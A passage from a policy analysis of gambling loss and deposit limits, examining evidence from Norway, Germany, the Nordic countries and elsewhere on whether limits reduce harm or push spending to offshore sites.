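| Multix terminals in kiosks and pubs (2019) | 650 | 2,700 | 10 minutes |
| Belago terminals in bingo halls (2019) | 900 | 4,400 | 5 minutes |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games (2020) | 4,000 | 10,000 | 90 seconds |
| All games together (since October 2016) | – | 20,000 | – |

Suppose a customer chooses a loss limit of NOK 3,000 a month. On the 4th she loses NOK 650 on a Multix terminal, and she can't bet on any Multix terminal in the country until the next day. By the 10th she has lost NOK 1,650 on the terminals and NOK 1,350 on football, so she can't bet on any Norsk Tipping game until the next month. If she had chosen the maximum limit of NOK 20,000, she could have kept betting on football.

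Sources disagree about the monthly loss limit for online casino games. It was NOK 10,000 when the overall limit began in 2016, and *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) gives the same figure for 2020. But *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues, 2024) reports a limit of NOK 20,000 in 2019, which Norsk Tipping later reduced.

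Their own data fit the lower figure better. In their sample of about 40,000 customers, the most anyone lost at the online casino in 2019 was NOK 115,928, just under the 120,000 that a monthly limit of 10,000 would allow over a year. On the sports betting game Oddsen, where only the overall limit applied, the largest loss was NOK 240,612, almost exactly twelve times 20,000.

The overall maximum is high, allowing losses of NOK 240,000 a year. *One size does not fit all* found that 15% of the gamblers in three national surveys had a pre-tax income below NOK 200,000, so they could lose more than they earned without breaking any rule. The study also cites Canadian research that put the threshold for likely gambling harm at about NOK 478 a month, less than a fortieth of the Norwegian maximum. The study itself found that the spending level that best separated people with gambling problems from others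 was lowest in the lowest income group and highest in the highest, which is an argument for tying limits to income.

Norsk Rikstoto's limit is also NOK 20,000 a month, and each company counts only losses on its own games. Someone who bets with both can therefore lose up to NOK 40,000 a month.

### How many customers reach the limit

Very few customers come near the overall maximum loss of NOK 20,000 a month. Rossow and colleagues report that, of the customers who lost money in 2019, half lost less than NOK 1,778 over the year and 99% lost less than NOK 41,732. Unless they had large wins in other months, those 99% can't have lost the full NOK 20,000 in more than two months.

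Losses remain concentrated among a small share of customers, even below the limit. The top 1% of losing customers accounted for 17.9% of all losses and the top 10% for 52.2%. The top 1% lost an average of about NOK 71,000 each, or NOK 5,900 a month, so even most of this group stayed well below the limit.

The lower limits on particular games affect heavy players much more. Losing the Multix maximum every month for a year comes to NOK 32,400, which equals the largest loss in the sample. The top 1% of Multix players (about 11 people) each lost at least NOK 31,917, so they must have been at or very near the limit almost every month.

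The limit seems to have made losses less concentrated. The top 1% accounted for 5.8% of losses on Multix, compared with 30.8% on Oddsen. The two games differ in many other ways, but a binding limit would produce this pattern.

Many heavy online players seem to reach their monthly loss limit early. Norsk Tipping interrupts anyone who plays online for an hour without stopping. Hopfgartner and his co-authors found that the number of interruptions fell during the second half of April 2020, jumped to its highest level on 1 May and then fell again. They attribute the jump to heavy players who had reached the limit in April and came back when it reset. The public holiday on 1 May probably contributed too. If they are right, the limit stops these players for part of each month, but they return as soon as it resets.

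### What customers say they do at the limit

In November 2016, a month after the overall limit took effect, Norsk Tipping sent a survey to 25,000 customers, and 2,352 replied. Nearly a third of those who replied (752) had reached their personal limit in October. Very few of them can have lost NOK 20,000, so most had presumably chosen a much lower limit.

The company's tracking software had already sorted customers into risk groups based on how they played. Among high-risk customers who reached their limit, 71% said they didn't play again until it was renewed, and 16% said they gambled with other companies, compared with 6% of low-risk customers.

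Even people affected by the limit mostly approved of it. Overall, 79% of respondents were positive about the maximum, as were 74% of those who had reached their personal limit and 67% of high-risk customers. But 28% of high-risk customers said they had set their personal limit high enough to lose as much as they wanted, compared with 18% of low-risk customers.

The 16% figure is probably too low. Fewer than one in ten customers replied, and those who had already moved most of their gambling to foreign sites had little reason to answer. The survey also covered only the first month, before people had much time to find alternatives. One of the three researchers worked for Norsk Tipping, and the company had paid a second researcher's firm for the work. Still, if anything close to 71% of high-risk customers do stop, the limit saves a lot of money for people who need it.

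As at the Melbourne casino, customers can set their compulsory limit higher than they can afford. *Gamblers' use of measures to prevent gambling problems and reduce harm* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2022) reports a 2019 national survey in which 23.2% of gamblers said they had at some point set a loss limit they could afford. Many of the rest only buy an occasional lottery ticket and don't need such a limit.

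### High limits and later losses at Norsk Rikstoto

Norsk Rikstoto sets a default limit of NOK 5,000 a month for customers who don't choose their own. Tørdal and her co-authors compared the last limit each customer had in 2021 with that customer's gambling in 2023, for all 104,413 customers who bet on horses in both years. The company's software rated each customer's risk of gambling problems.

| Last monthly limit in 2021 (NOK) | Customers | Average net loss in 2023 (NOK) | At moderate or high risk in 2023 |
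|---|---|---|---|
| None chosen | 15,722 | 4,447 | 4.4% |
| Up to 5,000 | 70,010 | 3,063 | 2.0% |
| 5,001–12,000 | 6,941 | 17,338 | 20.2% |
| 12,001–20,000 | 11,478 | 40,173 | 46.0% |
| Above 20,000 | 262 | 38,104 | 41.6% |

A high limit is a strong warning sign. Customers with limits between NOK 12,001 and 20,000 were 23 times as likely to be rated at moderate or high risk as those with limits of up to NOK 5,000. Part of this gap arises because the software partly bases its ratings on losses and limits.

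Tørdal and colleagues suggest that capping losses at NOK 5,000 a month could be a valuable public health measure. Their data can't show that it would work, because customers chose their own limits. But the cap would clearly affect the customers it should target, those with heavy losses. It would allow losses of up to NOK 60,000 a year, and a quarter of the people with monthly limits between NOK 12,001 and 20,000 lost more than NOK 63,804 in 2023.

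The table includes limits above NOK 20,000 because Norsk Rikstoto lets customers carry unused allowance forward for up to three months. Customers can also choose to add winnings from the past year to their loss allowance. These rules let some customers lose far more than the standard maximum. One customer whose limit in 2021 was between NOK 12,001 and 20,000 lost NOK 1.65 million in 2023, probably by betting earlier winnings. Losing earlier winnings may do less harm than losing rent money, but most people would not expect such a large loss under a limit of NOK 20,000 a month.

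### Problem gambling rose, then halved

Researchers at the University of Bergen surveyed the population in 2013, 2015, 2019 and 2022, using the problem gambling score. The table gives the results of the last three surveys as percentages of the population.

| Survey | Low risk | Moderate risk | Problem gambling | Measures since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7.7% | 2.3% | 0.9% | Online games with limits (2014) |
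| 2019 | 8.8% | 3.1% | 1.4% | Overall limit at Norsk Tipping (2016) |
| 2022 | 7.8% | 2.3% | 0.6% | Limit at Norsk Rikstoto and ban on foreign companies' advertising (2021) |

Problem gambling rose by about half between 2015 and 2019, even though the overall limit was in force for the last three of those four years. The increase was statistically significant, according to the University of Bergen's *Gambling and video game problems in the general adult population of Norway*, and the rate was also lower in 2013 than in 2019.

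Problem gambling rose despite the limit, though it might have risen further without one. The researchers suggest several causes, including more advertising, more gambling on phones and the growing popularity of aggressive games. The limit could do little about gambling on foreign sites, and people reported seeing more advertising from foreign companies than from the two Norwegian monopolies.

By 2022 the rate had more than halved. Norsk Tipping's overall maximum was the same in both years, so it can't explain the fall by itself. The lower limit for customers under 20 came too late to contribute. Norsk Rikstoto's limit took effect at the right time, but horse betting is a small part of Norwegian gambling.

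Some of these changes may also reflect differences in who answered the surveys. The response rate fell from 43.6% in 2013 to 40.8% in 2015 and 32.7% in 2019. Problem gamblers are so rare that the 2015 rate corresponds to only about 50 respondents.

If 1.4% of the population were problem gamblers but they were half as likely as everyone else to answer, the survey would find a rate of only 0.7%. So if problem gamblers answered as readily as other people in 2019 but only half as readily in 2022, that change could explain nearly the whole fall. There is no sign of such a sudden change, though, and the measured rate rose between 2015 and 2019 while the response rate fell, so a declining response rate doesn't automatically make problem gambling look rarer.

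A second study gives more reason for doubt. Pallesen, Syvertsen and colleagues (2023), in *Endring av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2019-2022*, surveyed the 2019 respondents again, and 4,956 of them (56.7% of those they could reach) answered. The share of these people with gambling problems did not change. But people who had gambling problems in 2019 were less likely to take part again, which left less room for improvement in the group that remained. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the fall.

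The 2022 survey was still the most recent in November 2025. *Kasinobølge bekymrer ekspertene* (Johnsen, 2026) reported that young men were seeking help for gambling problems soon after turning 18, and that many had started gambling as children. Reports from treatment services can't show how common gambling problems are, but they are a reason not to assume that the low rate found in 2022 has lasted.

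### Foreign advertising and payments

The measures against foreign companies fit the timing of the fall better than the overall limit does. In Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*, Ståle Pallesen, one of the researchers behind the surveys, attributes the fall to reduced advertising, stricter payment restrictions by banks and a national debt register introduced in 2019. A debt register lets lenders see what someone already owes, which makes it harder to borrow money to gamble.

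The follow-up study supports part of this explanation. People saw less gambling advertising in 2022 than in 2019, and the drop was largest for advertising by foreign companies. Those who had stopped having gambling problems said that advertising influenced them less than before, while those who had developed problems said it influenced them more. This could mean that advertising causes problems, or that people notice it more when they are struggling.

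Pallesen and colleagues also found that online casino players and sports bettors had moved from foreign companies to Norsk Tipping. Customers who switch become subject to Norsk Tipping's loss limit, so the restrictions on foreign companies may have worked partly by making the limit apply to more people. If so, neither measure alone explains the fall, because each would have had less effect without the other.

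### Removing the slot machines

The removal of the private machines in 2007 had a much clearer effect on gambling than the overall limit did. Engebø and colleagues combined telephone surveys of about 2,000 people a year. The share who had played slot machines or their replacements in the past year fell from about 19% in 2005–2007 to 1.5% in 2008–2013. Over the same period, the share who gambled on foreign websites rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%, so most slot machine players didn't move to those sites.

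Few people answered these surveys (about 10% of those called in June 2010), but that can hardly explain such a large drop. An earlier study of 1,293 slot machine players, interviewed before and after the removal, found that they gambled less and had fewer problems afterward.

Even so, the national surveys don't show an immediate improvement. According to the University of Bergen, rates of gambling problems were somewhat higher in surveys from 2005 to 2010 than in 2019, though differences in method make the surveys hard to compare. The removal also came too early to explain the fall after 2019.

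Norway's reform is also a poor test of limits because it replaced the country's machines with far fewer of them, kept each player's losses low and made everyone use a card, all at once. The low rate of machine gambling since then may be due as much to the removal of slot machines from places like bus stations as to the loss limit. The Australian estimates that used Norway's reforms to predict the effect of cards and limits alone are uncertain for the same reason.

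### Telephone calls to heavy losers

Since 2015 Norsk Tipping has phoned or written to some of the customers who lose the most. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial from 2017 that tested whether this helps. The researchers selected 3,009 people from the 0.5% of customers who had lost the most in the past year, a pool of about 10,000, and put them into groups of three with the same sex and similar ages and losses. One person in each group was to get a phone call, one a letter and one nothing.

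The callers told customers that they were among those who had lost the most. They asked customers to guess their losses over the past year and offered to tell them the real figure. They then discussed options such as a lower limit or a break from gambling. The average call took six minutes.

The researchers measured theoretical loss (the amount staked multiplied by the house edge) so that luck wouldn't obscure the result. Over the following year, it fell by 30% after a call, 13% after a letter and 7% in the control group.

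These figures cover only the groups in which both the call and the letter got through. Staff reached only 633 of the 1,003 people they were supposed to call, and people who answer the phone may be more ready to change. If the people they didn't reach behaved like the control group, the average fall among everyone assigned to a call was a little over 21%. That would still be three times the fall in the control group, a large effect for a six-minute conversation.

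The trial also indicates that the overall limit was too high for most of these customers. The NOK 20,000 limit was already in force, but their theoretical loss before the trial averaged only about NOK 5,500 per four weeks. Customers who got a call were more likely to set a lower limit.

The calls probably didn't drive the national trend, though. They began in 2015, just before problem gambling rose, and the trial drew on only 10,000 people. They could still have contributed to the fall if Norsk Tipping reached many more customers after 2019.

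### Forced breaks

Norsk Tipping's online customers have to stop for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. In April and May 2020, Hopfgartner and colleagues randomly assigned 21,129 players to breaks of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes to test whether a longer break would work better. Some players also saw how much they had won or lost that day.

After the usual 90-second break, half of the players were gambling again within about half a minute. After a 15-minute break, half waited at least another six and a half minutes, and a quarter waited at least 40 minutes. Some of them may have missed the end of the countdown, but the longer break seems to get more people to leave.

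The longer break didn't change how much people bet once they returned. In every group, stakes were typically about 20% lower after the break than before it, probably because people who have just played for an hour tend to be in an unusually intense session. Showing people their losses also had little or no effect.

Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) followed up in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, which examined what happened when everyone went back to 90-second breaks. Only a fraction of the effect remained, mainly among players who had been through many of the 15-minute breaks. Breaks therefore interrupt long sessions while they are in force but don't seem to lead many people to gamble less afterwards. They are also unlikely to explain the fall in problem gambling, since most players in the trial got only the same short break as before.

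### What depends on a state monopoly

Norway's system relies on a seller that is willing to give up some revenue from its highest-spending customers. Norsk Tipping, which is wholly state-owned, pays staff to phone the customers who lose the most and help them gamble less. Norway's private slot machine operators, by contrast, fought the government in court for years, and industry opposition helped end plans for compulsory cards in Nova Scotia and Tasmania.

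The top 1% of players accounted for 16.3% of losses at Norsk Tipping's online casino in 2019, while Rossow and colleagues cite 30% for online gamblers elsewhere. If the share in Norway had also been 30% and everyone else had lost the same amount, the casino would have taken in about 20% more. This is only a rough indication of how much revenue the limits may take away, because differences between the games and their customers could account for much of the gap between the two shares. But a private company would find it hard to give up that much revenue unless its competitors had to do the same.

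The monopoly also makes the limit simpler to enforce. One company runs nearly all the legal casino games and sports betting, so competitors do not need to share customer data. A country with many licensed companies could still have a common limit, as Germany does for deposits, but it would need a central register and a way to make every company use it.

State ownership doesn't remove the incentive to sell more gambling. Some of the revenue pays for sport and culture, so many Norwegians benefit from other people's losses. Norsk Tipping runs some of the games most closely associated with gambling problems, according to Science Norway. Pallesen says these games may be especially addictive, or people with gambling problems may just play more kinds of games.

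Norsk Tipping now wants to add online poker, and in September 2026 the government proposed changing the law to allow it (Lexander and Kessel, 2026, *Regjeringen foreslår lovendring for å la Norsk Tipping drive lovlig nettpoker*). The company says that 100,000 to 130,000 Norwegians already play poker on foreign sites, part of an illegal market worth about NOK 1.3 billion a year, and argues that they would be safer with a regulated company. A spokesperson for Spillavhengighet Norge, an organisation that works to prevent gambling addiction, sees some merit in this but worries that the other games on offer would tempt poker players.

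The proposal described in *Norway Proposes Letting Norsk Tipping Offer Online Poker* (Tupikova, 2026) includes a maximum loss of NOK 5,000 a day. At that rate, someone could lose the overall monthly maximum in four days.

The launch of Norsk Tipping's online casino in 2014 gives both sides some support. The share of Norwegians who played online casino, bingo or scratch games rose from 1.6% in 2008–2013 to 5.6% in 2014–2018, while the share using foreign sites stayed roughly level, at 4.2% and then 4.5%. Engebø and his co-authors count the steady foreign share as a success, because online gambling was growing quickly and foreign companies were advertising more. But the figures also suggest that many of Norsk Tipping's online players were new to these games, and that the state had brought them in.

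## Spending that moves elsewhere and limits that follow it

Norway can apply a single loss limit to most legal gambling because one company sells most of it. In other countries, a customer who reaches a limit can usually move their spending elsewhere, which researchers call displacement. For example, someone who would have lost €1,500 in a month might stop at a €1,000 limit and then lose €500 on another site. The limit would then change who gets the money but not how much the customer loses.

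### Where the blocked money can go

The money can go to another licensed seller, to an offshore seller (a gambling site that serves a country without that country's licence), to another kind of gambling, or to an account in someone else's name. Each move would leave different evidence.

| Where the money goes | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Another licensed seller | A register linking one person's accounts at every licensed site |
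| An offshore seller | Bank and card records from before and after the person reached the limit |
| Another gambling product | The same person's spending on every product, including in arcades and betting shops |
| Another person's account | Logins from a shared device, or payments from a card in a different name |

The evidence would also need a comparison group. Heavy gamblers may use several sites whether or not they have a limit, so someone who reaches a limit and also plays offshore isn't necessarily doing so because of the limit. Researchers would need to know whether that person's offshore spending rose after they reached the limit, and whether it rose more than offshore spending by similar people without a limit.

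Some Dutch gamblers may be spreading their deposits across several licensed sites. Since October 2024, customers have had to share details of their income to deposit more than a set amount with one site, generally €700 a month after withdrawals. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling* reports that the number of accounts in use each month rose from 1.29 million to 1.38 million in the second half of 2025, while the sites' revenue barely changed. The regulator thinks the deposit rule is the likely cause. It estimates that about 500,000 people played each month, so the average player used almost three accounts. Someone with accounts at three sites could generally deposit €2,100 a month before any site asked about their income. The regulator's explanation is plausible, but the rise came about a year after the rule, and people also open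 new accounts to collect sign-up bonuses.

A German survey gives some idea of how many people keep gambling elsewhere after reaching a limit. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, analysed answers from 1,000 customers of an online slots site in February 2022, along with their account records. Of these customers, 605 said they had reached Germany's €1,000 monthly deposit limit, and 253 of them (42%) said they had kept gambling. Fifty-one said they had used other sites that followed the German rules, 48 had used sites that didn't, and 15 had gone to physical venues. It isn't clear where the others gambled.

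On these figures, about 8% of the people who said they had reached the limit moved to sites that did not apply it. The share of money that moved was probably higher, because those who carried on gambling had deposited significantly more in the previous month than those who stopped. But according to the account records, only 76 of the 1,000 customers had ever deposited €1,000 in a month at this site. Some of the others who said they had reached the limit may have split their deposits between sites, and some may have meant a lower limit that they had set themselves. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people do when they reach a limit of any kind than of what they do at €1,000. The slots company ran the survey, and Auer works for neccton, the firm behind the study of Kindred's customers.

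There is much less evidence about borrowed accounts. Collerton and colleagues report that young people in Britain said they had gambled before they were 18 by borrowing logins. Borrowing a login would also get an adult past a spending limit, as extra cards did in Nova Scotia, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Why offshore spending is hard to measure

Most of the political argument is about offshore sites, and it usually centres on the licensed share, the percentage of gambling revenue that goes to licensed companies, which regulators call the channelling rate. Marionneau, Kristiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainties in measuring offshore gambling*, reviewed 32 reports that estimated the size of the offshore market in Denmark, Finland, Norway or Sweden. They concluded that there is no reliable standard method and the choice of method can change the estimate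 a great deal. Two reports on online gambling in Sweden in 2023 gave four different figures between them.

| Method | Licensed share |
|---|---|
| Survey, leaving out people who didn't know whether their site had a licence | 77% |
| Same survey, counting those people's sites as licensed | 85% |
| Web traffic, assuming that people spend 10 times as much offshore | 83% |
| Same web traffic, assuming that they spend 20 times as much | 70% |

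Surveys depend on people knowing which sites have a licence, and many don't. In another Swedish survey, 3% of gamblers said they used offshore sites and a further 17% weren't sure. People also forget or misjudge how much they have spent.

Traffic data show how often people visit a site but not what they spend there, so analysts have to assume an amount. If people spent the same offshore as on licensed sites, the traffic in the Swedish report would imply a licensed share of about 98%. Marionneau and colleagues found no empirical basis for assuming people spend 10 or 20 times as much offshore. In a Norwegian survey, 77% of offshore gamblers said they spent NOK 200 or less a month, compared with 86% of the state monopoly's customers. This suggests that typical players spend similar amounts in both places, although a few very heavy players could make the offshore average much higher.

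Many reports avoid the problem by using figures from H2 Gambling Capital, a private market-research company. Of the 24 studies that estimated the licensed share of revenue, 19 used its data. H2 doesn't publish its full method or a margin of error, and it often revises its figures. In 2022 it expected offshore companies to take more than €1.3 billion from the four countries in 2023, but by the spring of 2023 it had lowered that estimate to below €1 billion. Government reports that quoted the earlier figure aren't updated when H2 revises it.

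Payment data should be better, because banks record what people pay. An official interviewed for the Nordic review thought bank transactions could be the most reliable source, yet none of the 32 reports used them. Researchers would need legal access to the records, as well as data from the payment services that some gamblers use between their bank and a gambling site. They would also have to subtract withdrawals from deposits to calculate losses.

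Even an accurate licensed share can mislead about the effect of a limit. Suppose licensed companies take €900 million a year and offshore companies take €100 million, so the licensed share is 90%. A new limit then cuts licensed companies' revenue by €300 million, and nobody moves offshore. The licensed share falls to 86%, which looks like a growing black market even though offshore revenue hasn't changed. H2's data suggest that something similar happened in Finland, where the licensed share fell quickly after 2019 because the regulated market shrank, not because offshore gambling grew. To detect displacement, researchers need to look at how much gamblers lose offshore as well as the licensed share.

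In a 2019 Finnish population survey, 98% of people who gambled offshore also gambled in the regulated market, so few had left it entirely. A national limit can reach almost all of these people, but it covers only the 37% of their spending that takes place in the regulated market. They already have offshore accounts, so they can easily move that spending offshore too.

The gambling industry paid for 11 of the 32 Nordic reports, and governments paid for 18. Officials told the reviewers that companies publish high estimates of offshore gambling to argue against stricter rules. But the measured difference is fairly small. In Sweden in 2020, the licensed share averaged 83% in industry-funded reports and 85% in government-funded ones, excluding an experimental traffic analysis. Choices like those in the Swedish table make a bigger difference, and both reports behind that table had industry funding.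 Regulators also have an interest in low estimates, because a small black market suggests they are doing their job.

### Germany's limit across companies

Marionneau and colleagues' review of European rules in autumn 2024 found that Germany was the only country that required competing gambling companies to share a limit. When someone registers with a licensed company, it asks them to choose a monthly deposit limit that will apply at every licensed company, or to keep the one they already have. The company doesn't mention the €1,000 maximum unless the customer tries to enter a higher amount. This is sensible because high numbers on bet365's menu led customers to choose higher limits.

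The site sends the number to a central file run by the Joint Gambling Authority (GGL), the national regulator. If a customer with a €600 limit deposits €400 with a bookmaker, a slots site can accept only €200 more that month. A customer who wants a higher limit has to wait seven days. A second file records who is playing at any moment and prevents anyone from playing on two sites at once. The rules exempt slow games such as weekly lotteries. According to SBC News' *GGL plans for LUGAS expansion as lead evidence provider of German gambling* (2026), the system handled data from more than 60 companies and about five million registered players in 2025.

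Some customers can get a limit of up to €10,000 a month, and up to 1% of a company's active customers can get a limit above that, up to €30,000, if they are at least 21. Customers in both groups have to prove every year that they can afford it, and the company has to watch for signs of a gambling problem. Companies can't advertise these exceptions.

Customers with a higher deposit limit must also accept a loss limit of at most 20% of it. Someone who can deposit €10,000 can therefore lose at most €2,000, only twice the €1,000 of new money that an ordinary customer can deposit and lose. Someone with a €3,000 deposit limit can lose at most €600, which is less than an ordinary customer can. The exception mainly helps people who move large sums in and out of their accounts.

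The law took effect in July 2021, but the limit didn't work properly for almost two years. According to an interim evaluation by Germany's federal states (Länder, 2024), sports betting companies at first refused to connect to the central system, citing data protection, and many sued. They connected in the second half of 2022, after the authorities had set a deadline and warned that they would reconsider whether the companies were reliable. Most didn't report customers' higher limits to the central file until the GGL intervened in May 2023. The system was therefore far from complete in early 2022, which probably explains why some people in Auer and Griffiths' survey could reach the limit and carry on at another site that followed the rules.

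Because of these delays, the states concluded in January 2024 that it was too soon to say whether the limit needed changing. Their expert advisory board thought a shared limit could help prevent addiction, but that €1,000 was clearly too high, because research shows that people with gambling disorders spend much less than that in an average month. It also warned companies not to rely on a credit score alone when deciding who could afford more.

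The full evaluation was due by the end of 2026. *Evaluation of Germany's gambling regulation delayed until 2027* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the states now expect to finish it in the first quarter of 2027 and are unlikely to publish it before late spring. More than five years after the limit began, there is still no official estimate of how much it has reduced people's losses.

### How much Germans lose offshore

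Estimates of Germany's licensed share vary widely. The GGL reported 95% in 2025. A study sponsored by the German associations of online casinos and sports betting companies estimated that about half of online gambling takes place on offshore sites, according to Public Gaming's *Half of Germany’s online gambling is via offshore sites, study suggests*.

The most detailed estimate falls in between. Blockchain Research Lab's *Assessing the Black Market for Online Gambling in Germany* (2026), which the GGL paid for, surveyed 2,000 gamblers. Unlicensed sites accounted for 23% of their losses, and the researchers used this share to estimate that those sites took €547 million in 2024. Focus Gaming News' *German gambling regulator shines light on growing black market in new report* gives €466 million for 2023, so offshore revenue rose by 17% in a year. The €1,000 limit was the same in both years,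 although betting companies didn't fully apply it until partway through 2023.

The survey was not representative. Half of its respondents scored in the highest band for problem gambling, which suggests it reached people who gamble unusually heavily. If heavy gamblers are more likely to use offshore sites, 23% is too high for the market as a whole. The online casino association, however, thinks the figure is too low, according to Focus Gaming News' *German online casino association questions black-market data*.

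The result also depends on which games count as the online market. SBC News' *Germany is losing high-value gamblers to the black market* (2026) puts licensed online revenue at €3.6 billion in 2024. If offshore sites took another €547 million, their share of the total was only 13%. The larger market figure may include online lotteries, and few people need an offshore site to play those.

None of these estimates shows the limit's effect. Before July 2021, online gambling was illegal in every German state except Schleswig-Holstein, so almost all of it was unlicensed. The same treaty legalised it and introduced the limit, along with a €1 maximum stake on slots and mandatory breaks. The licensed market has attracted many players since then. It might have attracted more without the limit, but Germany has no comparable market without one to test this.

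### Limits in other countries

| Country | Maximum | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €1,000 a month in deposits | All licensed online sites together |
| Belgium | €200 a week in deposits | Each site separately |
| Netherlands | €700 a month in net deposits without proof of income (€300 for younger adults) | Each site separately |
| Sweden, from June 2020 | SEK 5,000 (about US$500) a week in deposits | Each site separately |
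| Finland | €500 a day and €2,000 a month in losses on fast games | The state monopoly |

Belgium's limit of about €870 a month is lower than Germany's, but it applies to each site separately, so a customer with accounts on two sites can deposit more than the German maximum. The Dutch rule has the same weakness, although it does require companies to check whether their biggest customers can afford to gamble.

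Sweden introduced its maximum temporarily during the pandemic, and by autumn 2024 it had no statutory maximum. In one government series in the Nordic review, the licensed share of Swedish online gambling was 88% in 2019, 85% in 2020 and 87% in 2021. These figures don't suggest a mass move offshore, but a change of two or three points is too small to interpret when a data company can revise its estimates by much more. The pandemic also disrupted sport and closed many venues, so the effect of the limit would be hard to isolate even with perfect data.

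Since 2022, the state-owned company Svenska Spel has limited its 18- and 19-year-old customers to deposits of SEK 1,000 a month. By its own estimate, the share of this group with potentially harmful gambling fell from 9% to 3%. But Sweden has many other licensed companies. If the heaviest young gamblers moved to one of them, Svenska Spel's figures would improve without anyone gambling less.

Finland avoided this problem because its monopoly was the only legal seller. Its loss limit covers fast games such as online slots, and customers must also choose a deposit limit for everything they play. They can't deposit money between midnight and 6 am. The loss limit doesn't stop someone who has lost €2,000 on slots from betting on sport, though their own deposit limit might. According to H2's data, the licensed share of Finnish online gambling fell from 56% in 2021 to an estimated 51% in 2024. A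 fall of that size could mean that people moved offshore or that they lost less money with the monopoly. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the regulated market shrank.

Finland plans to license private online companies in 2027, largely to bring offshore gambling back under its own rules. Each company will then probably apply its own limits, according to Marionneau and colleagues' European review. If so, Finland may bring more gamblers into the licensed market but lose the limit that covered all of their fast games.

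Spain and Austria are moving towards Germany's approach. Spain already requires customers to set a time limit and a deposit limit before each session of casino games, but these limits apply only to that session. In autumn 2024 it was also preparing a limit that would apply across the whole market. Austria's draft gambling law includes a central register of bans and limits, which the national public health institute, GÖG, welcomed in *Glücksspielreform* (2026).

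### Limits held by a bank

A bank can limit gambling without help from gambling companies. When a customer turns on a gambling block, the bank refuses payments to those companies. A bank spending limit allows payments up to a chosen amount. Banks can recognise most of these payments because card transactions carry a code for the type of business.

The gambling company can't turn off a block or limit like this, because the bank refuses the payment before any money reaches the company. The company can still use its software to try to persuade customers to change their settings, but they have to do that through the bank, which doesn't profit from their losses. The limit also applies across sites, so someone who has used up a €200 bank limit on licensed sites can't use the same card at an offshore site, as long as the bank recognises the payment as gambling.

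In an online experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, 6,049 people in Britain who gamble saw either a gambling block alone or a block together with one of four versions of a spending limit. Among people at no or low risk of harm, more used a tool when they could choose a limit. Three-quarters of participants wanted their bank to offer a spending limit. As with limits on gambling sites, a low default led people to choose lower amounts.

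The results were less encouraging for people already experiencing moderate or serious harm, because offering them a spending limit could lead them to choose it over a more protective block. Participants also found the limits harder to understand and use than the block. A bank could make it less likely that people choose a limit when they need a block by recommending the block to customers whose payments suggest a problem, but it would have to judge who those customers are. The participants weren't using their own money or bank accounts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the limits would reduce gambling in practice. The Behavioural Insights Team wants to test that with a bank.

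Bank limits can't stop customers from withdrawing cash and spending it in a betting shop or casino, as Collerton and colleagues point out. A payment to an online wallet or a cryptocurrency exchange may not look like gambling, and someone with accounts at three banks can set a separate limit at each or leave two of the accounts without one. Like deposit limits, bank limits leave customers free to gamble with their winnings.

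Governments can also use banks to make offshore gambling sites harder to pay. Finland and Norway block payments to offshore companies, and Sweden has a version aimed at transfers between online wallets. These measures make it harder to get around a limit on a customer's overall spending, though they don't set such a limit themselves.

### Do strict limits push heavy gamblers to worse sites?

Gambling companies argue that strict limits reduce protection for the players who need it most. In their view, casual players never notice a €1,000 limit, while heavy players leave for offshore sites that have no limits and do little to protect them.

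Blockchain Research Lab found that people staked more per session, played longer and lost more each month on unlicensed sites than on licensed ones. In the Nordic surveys, some offshore gamblers said they wanted to avoid a ban they had placed on themselves, so protective measures do send some people offshore. The more common reasons were bonuses, better odds and more interesting games.

Heavier play on offshore sites doesn't show that limits sent people there. People who gamble a lot may try more sites of every kind, and the same person could lose more on a site because it has high stakes and few interruptions. The German researchers said that protective rules in general made licensed sites less competitive, while SBC News named the €1,000 deposit limit and the €1 stake limit as the most likely causes. Problem gambling was only slightly more common among people who used only unlicensed sites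 (53%) than in the whole sample (50%), and the differences between user groups were not statistically significant.

Public health researchers reply that governments should keep the limits and make offshore sites harder to reach. A review of 42 publications, supported by the German health ministry and summarised in the University of Bremen's *Online Gambling*, recommends binding financial limits that researchers regularly evaluate. Marionneau and colleagues argue in the Nordic review that attracting players to licensed sites should be a means of reducing harm, not a goal in itself. If a country competes with offshore sites by offering equally harmful games, licensed sites' share of gambling can rise while harm stays the same or increases. The GGL also sees tougher enforcement as the answer, including action through payment companies and internet providers.

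The more people lose after they leave, the less displacement it takes to cancel out a limit's benefits. Suppose ten heavy gamblers each lose €3,000 a month, and a new loss limit stops them at €1,000. Eight stop there, and two carry on offshore. The limit still reduces the group's total losses unless those two lose more than €10,000 each offshore. That would be a huge increase, but nothing on an offshore site prevents it, and it could ruin them. Strict limits can therefore reduce losses overall and still leave a few people much worse off, which is a good reason to combine them with payment blocks and help for people who reach the limit.

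Norway's experience doesn't fit the industry's prediction very well. H2's data suggest that offshore gambling there shrank after 2021 while the licensed market held steady, even though Norway kept its loss limits. Enforcement against foreign companies probably explains much of this, so the licensed share can grow under a strict limit if a government restricts the alternatives.

Germany has begun to relax its rules on stakes but not on deposits. On 1 July 2026 it raised the maximum stake on online slots from €1 to €5 for customers who have never been in the national self-exclusion register. Players mostly learned of the change from gambling companies' advertising, according to the university research centre Forschungsstelle Glücksspiel's *Newsletter August 2026* (2026). The higher limit might tempt some heavy players back from offshore sites.

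In an open letter, the addiction organisation Glücksspielsucht NRW (2026) and its co-signatories argued that the change could have the opposite effect. A customer betting €5 a spin can expect to lose €1,000 in a little over two hours, compared with more than ten hours at €1. Players would reach the monthly limit sooner and have more of the month left to look for another site. The signatories asked the GGL to suspend the increase until the full evaluation was available.

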